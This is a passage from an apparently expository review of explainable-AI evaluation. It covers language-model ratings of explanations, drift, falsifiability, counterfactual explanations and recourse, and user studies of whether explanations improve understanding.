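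To check the language model's ratings, 48 paid participants rated six explanations of predictions about a single telephone customer. The main comparison used four of the explanations and all eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of average ratings. The correlation between people and the language model was 0.693. This correlation can be high even if they disagree about which explanation is best, because it also reflects differences between qualities. For example, both might rate the explanations as clearer than they are actionable. Within a single quality, the correlations ranged from −0.894 for actionability to 1 for simplicity and transparency, but each was based on only four explanations, which is too few to draw any conclusion.

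The faithfulness ratings are the most doubtful. The language model received a description of the task, the type of model, the name of the explanation method, the prediction and some of the customer's details. It couldn't run the model being explained, so it couldn't test whether an explanation was true. Its faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME barely correlated with a deletion test (−0.127). They correlated with stability, at up to 0.749, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP did better than LIME on both. The language model might also have been repeating what people commonly write about SHAP. The human raters couldn't inspect the model being explained either, so even perfect agreement between them and the language model would only have shown that they found the same explanations convincing.

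Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their system as a way to screen many explanations before a study with people, not to replace one. Such screening is reasonable for judging clarity or simplicity. A deletion test has faults as a measure of faithfulness, but it is at least an experiment on the model.

### Explanations that go out of date

Nearly all these tests assume that the model and the data stay the same. Stefanowski points out that many systems work with data that change over time, and that explanations designed for a fixed model can become stale, inconsistent or misleading. For example, if a lender retrains its model every month, an explanation from January describes a model that the lender has since replaced.

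An explanation can change even if the model doesn't. Take the AND lender again, with the average applicant as SHAP's reference. When half of all applicants had each feature, an applicant with both got 0.375 for each. Now suppose that the economy improves and 80% of applicants have a steady income, still unrelated to their debt. The average output rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Knowing only that an applicant has a steady income gives an expected output of 0.5, and knowing only that she has low debt gives 0.8. The new attributions are

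$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(0.5-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.15,$$
$$\phi_{\text{debt}} = \tfrac12(0.8-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.45.$$

The applicant, the rule and the decision are the same as before, but debt now appears three times as important as income. Each explanation is correct for its own reference group. A test that compared them and reported the method as unstable would be wrong, because the difference comes from a change in the population. Anyone who wants to check an attribution later therefore needs to know which version of the model it describes and which reference data it used.

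### What would refute an explanation?

Longo and colleagues want explanations to be falsifiable, a more basic requirement than a better metric. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule something out so that an experiment could prove it wrong. Longo and colleagues are concerned about accountability, because an explanation that blames the wrong part of a system could get people held responsible for a mistake they had nothing to do with. They write that it is currently unclear when an explanation counts as incorrect. Moshkovitz and colleagues also call for falsifiable claims, and warn that an explanation can be faithful but too coarse to be useful. For example, "Your financial circumstances affected the decision" would pass almost any test of a lender's model because it rules out almost nothing.

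Longo and colleagues suggest testing explanations the way scientists test hypotheses, but they don't specify the tests. Here is what those tests could look like for the examples used so far.

| Claim | Test | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| With low debt, this applicant would have got the loan | Change only her debt and run the model again | The model still refuses her |
| A steady income and low debt are enough for approval | Keep both and vary everything else | A single refusal |
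| Income's Shapley value is 0.5, compared with an applicant who has neither feature | Recalculate it with the same baseline | A clearly different number |
| The classifier needs the copyright tag to find a horse | Cut the tag out of many horse pictures | It still finds the horses |
| Age is associated with the disease | Compare age and disease in a large set of patients | No association |

The last claim is about the world, so an experiment on the model can't test it. In the blood-pressure example, the data would refute that claim, but it would still be true that the model's output changes with the recorded age. The claim about the Shapley value is easy to test, but a successful recalculation only shows that the arithmetic was right. If the software estimates the value by random sampling, the claim needs a margin of error, or every rerun would refute it.

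Ordinary phrases such as "the decision was based on income" are harder to test because they can mean several things. Under the OR rule, for example, a steady income is sufficient for approval but not necessary. A test can count against the explanation only once it is clear whether "based on" means sufficient or necessary.

The person checking an explanation also has to be able to run the test. A bank can check the first claim in the table by running its model once more, but the applicant who receives the explanation usually can't run the model.

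## Can an explanation tell a person what to change?

A rejected loan applicant who can't run the bank's model has to rely on what the bank tells her. If the bank says she would have got the loan with less debt, it has given her a counterfactual explanation, and she will probably read it as advice. The advice gives her recourse only if it describes steps she can take to get a different decision. A counterfactual can be correct about the model without giving her recourse, because her income and debt may affect each other, she can't change some of her circumstances, and the bank may replace the model before she applies again.

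### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain a decision without describing the model's internal logic. In their definition, all the features that the explanation doesn't mention stay the same. To find one, a program looks for an input $x'$ that is close to her real input $x$ and gets the desired output $y'$:

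$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and $d$ measures how far the new input is from the real one. The program solves for $x'$, increases $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$. The optimisation software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights on fixed data can also run this search, which adjusts the data and keeps the weights fixed.

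Suppose a lender calculates a score of 0.05 times income minus 0.1 times debt, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £15,000 scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the lender refuses her. Her score would reach 1 if she earned £10,000 more or owed £5,000 less.

Which change is smallest depends on how the program measures distance. If it simply adds up the changes in pounds, the nearest counterfactual is £5,000 less debt. If it uses straight-line distance, the nearest is £2,000 more income together with £4,000 less debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes after dividing each one by the feature's typical spread:

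$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}.$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, the median of people's distances from the median value of feature $k$. A change therefore counts for less if the feature varies a lot between people. If the spread is £15,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, £10,000 more income counts as 10/15, or about 0.67, and £5,000 less debt counts as 1, so the program recommends a higher income. If the spread for income is £10,000, the two options tie, and so does any mixture of them, such as £5,000 more income and £2,500 less debt. None of these calculations include the applicant's own effort. She may find it easy to repay a debt and impossible to get a raise, however much other people's incomes vary.

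Longo and colleagues list five properties a counterfactual should have and note that most methods aim for only some of them. The table applies the five properties to the same lender.

| Property | Meaning | A suggestion that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | The change is as small as possible | £30,000 more income, when £10,000 is enough |
| Plausibility | The new values could belong to a real person | A debt of minus £5,000 |
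| Sparsity | Few features change | Small changes to both income and debt, when one change is enough |
| Diversity | Several suggestions offer real alternatives | Three ways to reduce debt and none to raise income |
| Feasibility | The person can make the change | Repaying £5,000 by tomorrow with no savings |

Some of these properties conflict. With straight-line distance, the nearest counterfactual changes both features, so a sparser suggestion is further away. Plausibility also needs a separate check, because the search may otherwise find an input that is close to the original but unrealistic. On an image classifier, it can find edits that people barely notice but that change the predicted label. Wachter and colleagues suggest that these altered images fall slightly outside the range of real images.

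### When one change causes another

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all other features constant, but a real applicant can't do that. Suppose she uses £200 of every extra £1,000 she earns to pay off debt. Each extra £1,000 then adds 0.05 to her score directly and another 0.02 through her lower debt. She needs 0.5 more, so a raise of about £7,100 (0.5/0.07 × £1,000) is enough. The original counterfactual correctly describes what the model does when only income changes, but as advice it overstates the raise she needs by almost £3,000.

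The opposite mistake is worse. If a better-paid job requires a car she has to buy on credit, each extra £1,000 of income might add £500 to her debt. The two effects on her score, +0.05 and −0.05, cancel out, so no raise would get her the loan.

Predicting these effects requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature responds to the others. For the applicant who pays off debt, the equation could be

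$$\text{debt}=U-0.2\times\text{income},$$

where $U$ stands for everything else that affects her debt. Her current figures give $U=15+0.2\times 40=23$. If her income rises to £47,143, the equation gives a debt of £13,571 and the lender's formula gives a score of 1.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use this procedure to look for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest successful applicant. They prove that a person who acts on an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to end up with the features it describes only if the features she changes don't affect any others. In their example of how this can fail, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill to match the higher altitude in a counterfactual. The new site is also colder, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

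They also tried the method on German Credit, the loan dataset used in several of the studies of disagreement. For one 32-year-old man whom the model rated as a risk, the ordinary method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 such people, the ordinary method's suggestions took on average 39% more effort than the causal method's with a logistic regression model and 65% more with a decision tree. However, the researchers estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, then used the same equations to predict what each action would achieve, so the estimated differences in effort are real only if the equations are right.

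### Why the causal model is hard to learn

A bank's records might show that people who earn £1,000 more have £200 less debt on average. They may use the extra income to pay off debt, or careful people may tend both to earn more and to borrow less, in which case a raise wouldn't change anyone's debt. The records would look the same either way, but in the second case the advice would fail. If the applicant gets a raise of £7,143 and her debt stays at £15,000, she scores 0.86 and the lender refuses her again. This is why Longo and colleagues call it extremely difficult to find causal relationships in observational data, meaning data that people collect without changing anything.

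An experiment that gave randomly chosen people a raise could settle the question on average, but *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that it still might not settle it for a particular applicant. As an invented example, suppose that half of the people who take a budgeting course end up with low debt, and so do half of those who don't take it. The course may have no effect on anyone, or it may lead to low debt for everyone who would otherwise have had high debt and high debt for everyone who would otherwise have had low debt. An experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because nobody both takes the course and skips it. For an applicant who would have high debt without the course, it is useless in the first case and certain to work in the second.

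The proof uses a similar pair of causal models, which imply the same results for all observations and experiments but different outcomes for one individual. However much data a bank has, it generally can't guarantee an applicant recourse unless it knows the true causal equations or the features she changes affect no others.

A guarantee is a high standard, though, and most advice in life comes without one. Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to find actions that will probably work. One considers many possible causal equations that fit the data and recommends an action only if

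$$\mathbb{E}[h]\ge 0.5+\gamma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[h]}.$$

Here $h$ is the classifier's output after the action, and an output of 0.5 means approval. $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is the average of $h$ over the possible equations, $\mathrm{Var}[h]$ measures how much $h$ varies, and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the advice is. The more uncertain the result, the further the average must be above 0.5.

The other method estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. For the budgeting course, it would correctly find no average benefit, but it couldn't identify the people the course helps. On artificial and partly artificial loan data, both methods gave more reliable advice than a single best guess at the equations. Both still require an expert to know which features affect which others, and any mistake the expert makes will carry over into the applicant's advice.

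### Features that nobody can change

A program can easily be kept from telling people to become younger. A feature like a credit score is harder to handle, because nobody can set it directly but it may rise when a person saves more. A program that treats the score as fixed will underestimate the effect of saving. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore distinguish features that can't change at all, such as race, from those that can change only as a result of something else. They also allow conditions on how a feature changes, such as that age can only increase.

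People with identical figures can also differ in which changes are feasible for them. One applicant could sell a car to repay £5,000, while another needs hers to get to work. *Show Me How* (2025), a paper on counterfactuals for people without technical training, notes that other researchers blame impractical suggestions partly on the programs' lack of such context. A lender could get this information by asking applicants which changes they are able to make.

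Some people have no way to change the decision. A pensioner with a fixed income of £10,000 and a debt of £15,000 scores −1 with this lender. Clearing the debt would raise her score only to 0.5, so she can't get the loan whatever she does. A program that doesn't check feasibility would still produce a nearest counterfactual for her, and she might spend years working towards it. She would be better off if the lender told her that no change she can make would be enough.

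A counterfactual may be valuable evidence even if the person can't act on it. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. With the distance measures they used, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the prediction for that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one way to change the output. An employer therefore couldn't disprove discrimination by producing only counterfactuals that leave race unchanged.

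### Advice that expires

The methods described so far assume that the lender will use the same model when the applicant returns. Suppose she spends a year reducing her debt to £10,000, as the lender suggested. Meanwhile the lender retrains its model on newer data, and the weight on debt changes from 0.1 to 0.11. She now scores 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, and the lender refuses her again.

The smallest sufficient change is especially vulnerable to this because it takes her exactly to the score she needs. If she had repaid another £1,000, she would have scored 1.01 under the new model. But a safety margin takes extra money and time, and she may not need it if the model stays the same. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, cites research on counterfactuals that survive changes to the model and on the trade-off between the effort recourse requires and its robustness.

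No margin can protect the applicant against every possible new model. The lender could instead take on the risk by promising to honour its advice for a fixed period. It has a reason not to, because it would sometimes have to lend to people whom its new model rates as too risky.

### Useful advice can't always be steady

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that giving people advice that works can conflict with giving similar people similar advice, which they might reasonably expect. The paper treats an explanation as a direction in which to change the features, with one number for each feature. An explanation provides recourse if moving in that direction leads to a good enough result within the distance the person can manage. If several directions work, the explanation can give any of them, and if none works,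 it can be anything. An explanation is robust if a small change in the input never changes the explanation abruptly.

Even with this generous definition of recourse, they show that for some models, no method can both be robust and provide recourse everywhere. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about guessing, their theorem covers every method that gives a single direction, including counterfactual explanations.

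Their example is a website that checks whether a profile picture has enough contrast. The numbers here are invented. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, and suppose the website accepts a picture if $x^2$ is at least 1, so the background can be either much lighter or much darker than the person. Suppose also that a user can change $x$ by at most 1.5.

At $x=0.6$ the website rejects the picture, and the only fix within reach is to lighten the background, because darkening it enough would take a change of 1.6. At $x=-0.6$ the only fix within reach is to darken it. The advice must therefore be positive at 0.6 and negative at −0.6. If it changes without a jump, it must be zero somewhere in between, and a user there gets no direction even though every picture in that range can be fixed.

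SmoothGrad never jumps, so there must be models for which it fails to provide recourse. Fokkema and colleagues tested several methods on a rejected picture that would have been accepted with a darker background. The gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Changing all the pixels equally doesn't affect the contrast, so none of these explanations would have helped the user. A nearest counterfactual always provides recourse when some is available, but it jumps. Someone at $x=0.01$ would be told to lighten the background, while someone at $x=-0.01$ would be told to darken it.

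Fokkema and colleagues argue that recourse should take priority when the two goals conflict. This seems right, because both of those users would get their pictures accepted. The abrupt change in advice could still be awkward for a lender, since a customer who corrects a small error in her application and is then told the opposite has reason to doubt both answers.

The problem doesn't arise when any mixture of two acceptable inputs is also acceptable, because the nearest counterfactual in straight-line distance is then always unique and changes smoothly with the input. The lender's model, which combines income and debt, meets this condition. The website's model doesn't, because averaging a very light background and a very dark one can give a background that matches the person. The researchers expect conflicts with most models used in practice, since adding a single squared feature to a linear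 model is enough to cause one. They don't measure how many real users would be affected.

A picture is equally far from both solutions only at exactly $x=0$. Such ties may be rare, but ignoring them doesn't remove the problem, because a small change to a picture near that point can reverse the advice. A more promising remedy is to give people all the directions that work. Users near the middle would learn that they can either lighten or darken the background. As $x$ changes, an option may drop off the list when it goes out of reach, but the advice never simply reverses. This is also a practical argument for diversity, although a long list of options may be harder to use.

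### Do people act on explanations?

Recourse concerns people a decision affects, but professionals who work with a model also need to act on its explanations. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do when using an AI system. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient, and the teachers imagined placing students in computer science courses. All the participants looked at a mock-up of the system's screen, thought aloud about their decision, and described what they expected the buttons to do.

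From these interviews, the researchers compiled 60 actions and 12 categories of information that people would rely on when taking them. Some actions use the system, such as opening a patient's record or asking how the system works. Others happen outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to a student's parents. Few of these examples resemble the advice in a counterfactual. A doctor who doubts a recommended dose may need to know whether the system considered the patient's other drugs, and whom to call if it didn't.

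The catalogue also counts changes of mind as actions. One doctor, asked how they would use information about the model's variables, answered, "I think I would trust the application more." Changes in belief matter, but counting them makes it too easy to call an explanation actionable, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation would qualify. Mansi and colleagues suggest a more demanding use of the catalogue, in which developers state which action each piece of information is supposed to lead to, then watch whether users take it. Developers could then test whether an explanation is actionable.

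The interviews can't serve as that test because they record what 14 people said they would do in an imagined situation with a non-interactive screen. People may behave differently during a busy shift.

Experiments with users are also scarce in research on counterfactuals. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) cites a 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of studies included a user evaluation and 7% compared different methods with users. Longo and colleagues cite a survey that found user evaluations in 36 of 127 papers, or 28%.

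Existing user studies give mixed results. *Designing User-Centric Metrics* describes two experiments by Warren and colleagues in 2023, with more than 330 participants between them. People who saw counterfactuals predicted the model's outputs more accurately than people who saw causal explanations or no explanation. Counterfactuals that changed only categories, such as yes to no, were easier to interpret than those that also changed numbers. But in a 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues, counterfactuals that scored well on proximity and sparsity often didn't match users' preferences. A developer who optimises only those two properties may therefore be improving something users care little about.

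Testing whether people can predict a model's output, or which suggestions they prefer, doesn't show whether an explanation helps them get a loan. To test recourse directly, researchers would randomly give some refused applicants a counterfactual and others an ordinary refusal letter, then follow both groups for a year or two. They would record who tried to follow the advice, how much time and money that took, and who was approved on reapplying. They would also need to check who repaid, because an applicant who changes her figures just enough to get approved may end up with a loan she can't afford.

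## Do explanations help people understand the model?

Researchers seldom check whether explanations help people understand a model. Only 36 of the 127 papers on counterfactuals in the survey that Longo and colleagues cite included user evaluations, and such evaluations are also scarce for other kinds of explanation. In the experiments that have been done, a few kinds of explanation helped people predict what a model would do, but many made no measurable difference, and people often said they understood a model whose outputs they couldn't predict.

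In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues give the lowest estimate of how often researchers test explanations on people, 0.7% of papers. They searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases such as "human feedback" or "user interview" in their titles or abstracts. They read these 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, 109 mentioned people in their abstracts but had no such test, and 16 were off topic.

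The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and its list of phrases left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues accept that they may have missed papers, but point out that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five tested a method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

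### How researchers measure understanding

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so many researchers test whether a model is simulatable, meaning that people can predict its output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, a participant studies some inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, then predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, she sees one input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. In the lender example from earlier sections, she might predict whether a new applicant will get a loan (forward), or whether an approved applicant would still get one without a steady income (counterfactual).

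A badly designed test can make a useless explanation look good. LIME's explanations, for example, include an estimate of the model's output, so a participant asked to predict that output can read it off the explanation. Hase and Bansal therefore explain some cases and test people on others. A participant can also do well by ignoring the model and answering the question correctly herself, because a good model is usually right too. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal choose cases so that the model is wrong on half of them.

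Another approach is to have people spot the model's mistakes. In HIVE, a test that Kim and colleagues published in 2022, participants see four predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and choose the one they think is correct. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object that this kind of test simplifies some explanations to make the task easier, which they consider unfair to methods whose explanations were already simple. The test also measures something narrower than simulatability, since a person can learn to recognise a suspicious explanation without being able to predict what the model will do next.

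The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability, and how well people and AI perform together. A study can report good results on trust or usability without showing that anyone understood the model.

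### What happens when people have to predict the model

Hase and Bansal ran both simulation tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students worked with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and others with one that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each student predicted the model's outputs first without explanations and then with the help of one of five explanation methods. Without explanations, students were right about 71% of the time on the income records and 63% on the reviews, compared with 50% for guessing.

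LIME raised accuracy on the income records by 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. No other method had a clear effect on the records, and no method had a clear effect on the reviews. When the researchers grouped the results by type of test instead, they found one more improvement, a 9.5-point gain in counterfactual simulation accuracy from explanations that compare an input with a similar known example. These explanations came from a separate network that makes its decisions through such comparisons, so this result provides little evidence about post-hoc explanations of ordinary black boxes.

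Two clear improvements in 20 comparisons are weak evidence, because about one in 20 would pass the usual statistical threshold by chance even if no method worked. Colin and colleagues also criticise designs in which everyone first takes the test without explanations, because practice alone can improve the second score. But practice should have helped the users of all five methods, and on the income records the LIME group improved more than twice as much as any other. The confidence intervals were wide, so some of the other methods may also have helped a little.

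One of the film reviews shows that an explanation can be accurate without helping people predict the model's output. The network rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and students had to predict its output after several edits, one of which changed "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor, a method that looks for a rule under which the output almost always stays the same, gave the word "bittersweet" as its explanation. This rule applies only when the word is present, so it didn't help predict the output after the word was replaced. That edit changed the output to negative, but only 7 of 13 responses predicted this after the students had seen explanations from the various methods.

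Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment with image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied 15 images in three rounds of five, and after each round predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without explanations. There were three tasks:

- The wolf task repeated the earlier experiment with wolves and huskies, using a classifier that relied on the background.
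- The leaf task used two plant families that people without training can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- The fox task used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

For each task, separate groups saw heatmaps from six methods, no explanations, or a control map that highlights visually striking parts of an image without using the classifier at all. The researchers measured usefulness as

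$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{\mathbb{P}\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{\mathbb{P}\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same images without them. A value above 1 means explanations helped. The table combines the three rounds.

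| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad improved people's predictions in the wolf task by a statistically significant amount. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM's heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 63% for people who had seen no explanations. In the leaf task, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients also helped significantly, but less. No method helped in the fox task. The plain gradient was one of the least useful methods for wolves but one of the most useful for leaves, so developers can't assume that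 a method will work on one task because it worked on another.

Colin and colleagues conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results only partly support this, since the control group did slightly better in the leaf task than the group without explanations. The control is still useful because it shows that the successful heatmaps didn't help merely by making people look at the pictures more carefully.

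The researchers suggest that heatmaps failed with foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for, the same difficulty as with the highlighted teeth of the "young adult". This matters less for wolves and huskies, because snow is easy to tell from grass. The researchers also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the similarity was greater. Their explanation is plausible, but the correlation covers only three sets of images, which differ in other ways too.

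*How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, reports similarly mixed results. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they often had no effect or even made it worse. Benefits were rarer in tasks that focused on the image than in tasks that focused on the AI.

### Do people learn more from a more faithful explanation?

Colin and colleagues also compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score, the common measure of faithfulness. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. This doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant, because the methods also differ in how complicated their heatmaps look, and the deletion score is an imperfect measure.

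In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constructed the explanations themselves to separate faithfulness from these other differences. They showed participants wandering curves, each with an extra peak or dip, and presented them as inputs to an AI that sorts curves into two classes. The AI was simulated and always put curves with the extra peak in one class and curves with the extra dip in the other. A heatmap was meant to highlight the part of the curve that decided the class. For one group it marked the right place, and for the others the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped with the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%.

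The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, could not rely on general knowledge as they could have with photographs of animals. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's output for another 20 with the heatmap but no feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
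|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Less accurate heatmaps reduced understanding. People were significantly less accurate when the heatmap had 70% or 55% overlap than when it was fully correct. The effect of a small error is less clear. People's accuracy was 6.6 points lower at 85% overlap than at 100%, but the confidence interval ranged from a 14.8-point fall to a 1.7-point rise.

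In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants with 70% overlap were right only 54.4% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall when overlap dropped to 55%. Baer and colleagues could rule out a fall of 10 points or more between these two levels, and they suggest that there is a threshold below which further errors make no difference. A simpler reading is that a moderately wrong heatmap was already nearly useless for this task. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the bad heatmaps were merely uninformative or drew people's attention away from the right place.

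In the group with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs, and many of the others did little better than guessing. As in the fox task, the heatmap showed participants where to look, but they had to work out that a peak meant one class and a dip meant the other. Some participants described only the highlighted areas and never mentioned the shape of the curve.

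### When does a good prediction amount to understanding?

Twelve of those 23 accurate participants named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Whether the nine understood the AI depends on what understanding is. Each of the three philosophical accounts of understanding that Longo and colleagues describe would require a different test.

The traditional account accepts only true explanations, so a researcher would have to check that both the explanation of the model and the participant's own description are true. The nine participants would fail this check. Baer and colleagues could run it because they had made up the rule, but nobody can run it on a black box whose reasoning is unknown.

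At the other extreme, if even a false account can lead to understanding, a researcher needs to measure only what people can do with it, such as predict the model's output. The nine would pass by that standard. But a false account may work only on familiar cases. Suppose someone believes that the wolf classifier detects snow, when it actually responds to any white background. She will predict it correctly until she sees a husky in front of a white wall. On this view, a good test therefore needs unusual cases as well as typical ones.

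The intermediate account allows some parts to be false, so the researcher would have to decide before the test which parts must be true. In the experiment with the curves, a participant might have to know that peaks and dips decide the class, but could be wrong about how wide they are.

The tests also measure different kinds of understanding. Forward simulation mainly measures what Longo and colleagues call functional understanding, which is knowing which outputs go with which inputs. Counterfactual simulation comes closer to measuring whether people know why the model made a particular prediction. Asking people to describe the pattern comes closer to measuring whether they understand the whole model, although Baer and colleagues warn that people may find an abstract pattern hard to put into words. Functional understanding may be enough for many users, but a developer who has to repair the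 model needs to know what causes its errors.

### Feeling informed without being informed

People's own reports are a poor substitute for any of these tests. In the experiment with the curves, 59% of participants with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% agreed, although their group did little better than guessing and nobody in it predicted more than 75% of the outputs correctly. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly had almost no correlation with it when they weren't. A developer who relied on ratings would therefore be least able to detect poor understanding when the explanations were bad.

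Hase and Bansal also found a gap between how helpful explanations seemed and how much they helped. They asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output. On the income records, a combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings, averaging 5.1, but raised students' accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Across the counterfactual tests, they found no evidence that students did better with the explanations they rated more highly. They couldn't rule out a modest relationship, in which each extra rating point would go with about five more percentage points of accuracy.

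Psychologists call one form of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how something like a zip works until they have to explain it step by step. The results with the curves are consistent with this illusion, but they aren't a direct test of it, because participants rated their understanding only once. A direct test would have them rate it, write out the model's rule in detail, and then rate it again. If their ratings fell sharply, that would mean the explanation had made them think they understood the model better than they did.

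Technical training doesn't reliably prevent people from misusing or misreading explanations. The data scientists in the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues misused explanation tools they were enthusiastic about, and the clinical-trial researchers misread Shapley values near zero. Suh and colleagues cite research showing that experts in a subject can be vastly overconfident about explanation methods they helped to design. This matters because, in a few of the papers Suh and colleagues reviewed, researchers developed a model with experts' help but never formally tested it with experts.

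An explanation can also satisfy people without telling them anything useful. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues of a prototype app that recommended food. Some users got "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but contain no useful information. These increased users' trust and sense of understanding about as much as real explanations did, although the study was small.

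Shymanski and colleagues tested the same idea with a computer tutor for chess. Online participants practised on up to ten puzzles, and when they chose a wrong move, the tutor recommended the right one. One group got no explanation. Another got a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. The third got an explanation they could reuse in other puzzles, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then solved up to five test puzzles without help and rated their experience.

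The researchers report that their results support their main claim, that most explanations make users more satisfied regardless of the explanations' quality. This is good reason to doubt studies that show only that users prefer an explanation to none. The results are weaker evidence about any particular method, because the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves instead of generating them with an algorithm. They also exclude obviously false explanations from their claim, and cite a study in which explanations that went against users' expectations made the model seem less accurate. A faithful explanation that shows a model relying on a copyright tag could therefore get worse ratings than an empty one.

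### Faults in the studies and what would correct them

*Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that included a user study. It found widespread problems with reproducibility and the discussion of limitations, and many studies lacked a baseline or placebo for comparison. The participants and tasks were also often unlike the real users and settings. Longo and colleagues add that inappropriate statistical analysis is common.

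Suh and colleagues found that of the 128 papers with a human test, 13 didn't report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Some relied on two or three experts. Many used students to evaluate explanations meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity specialists. In many papers, the test was just asking people whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to a clearly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical mistakes.

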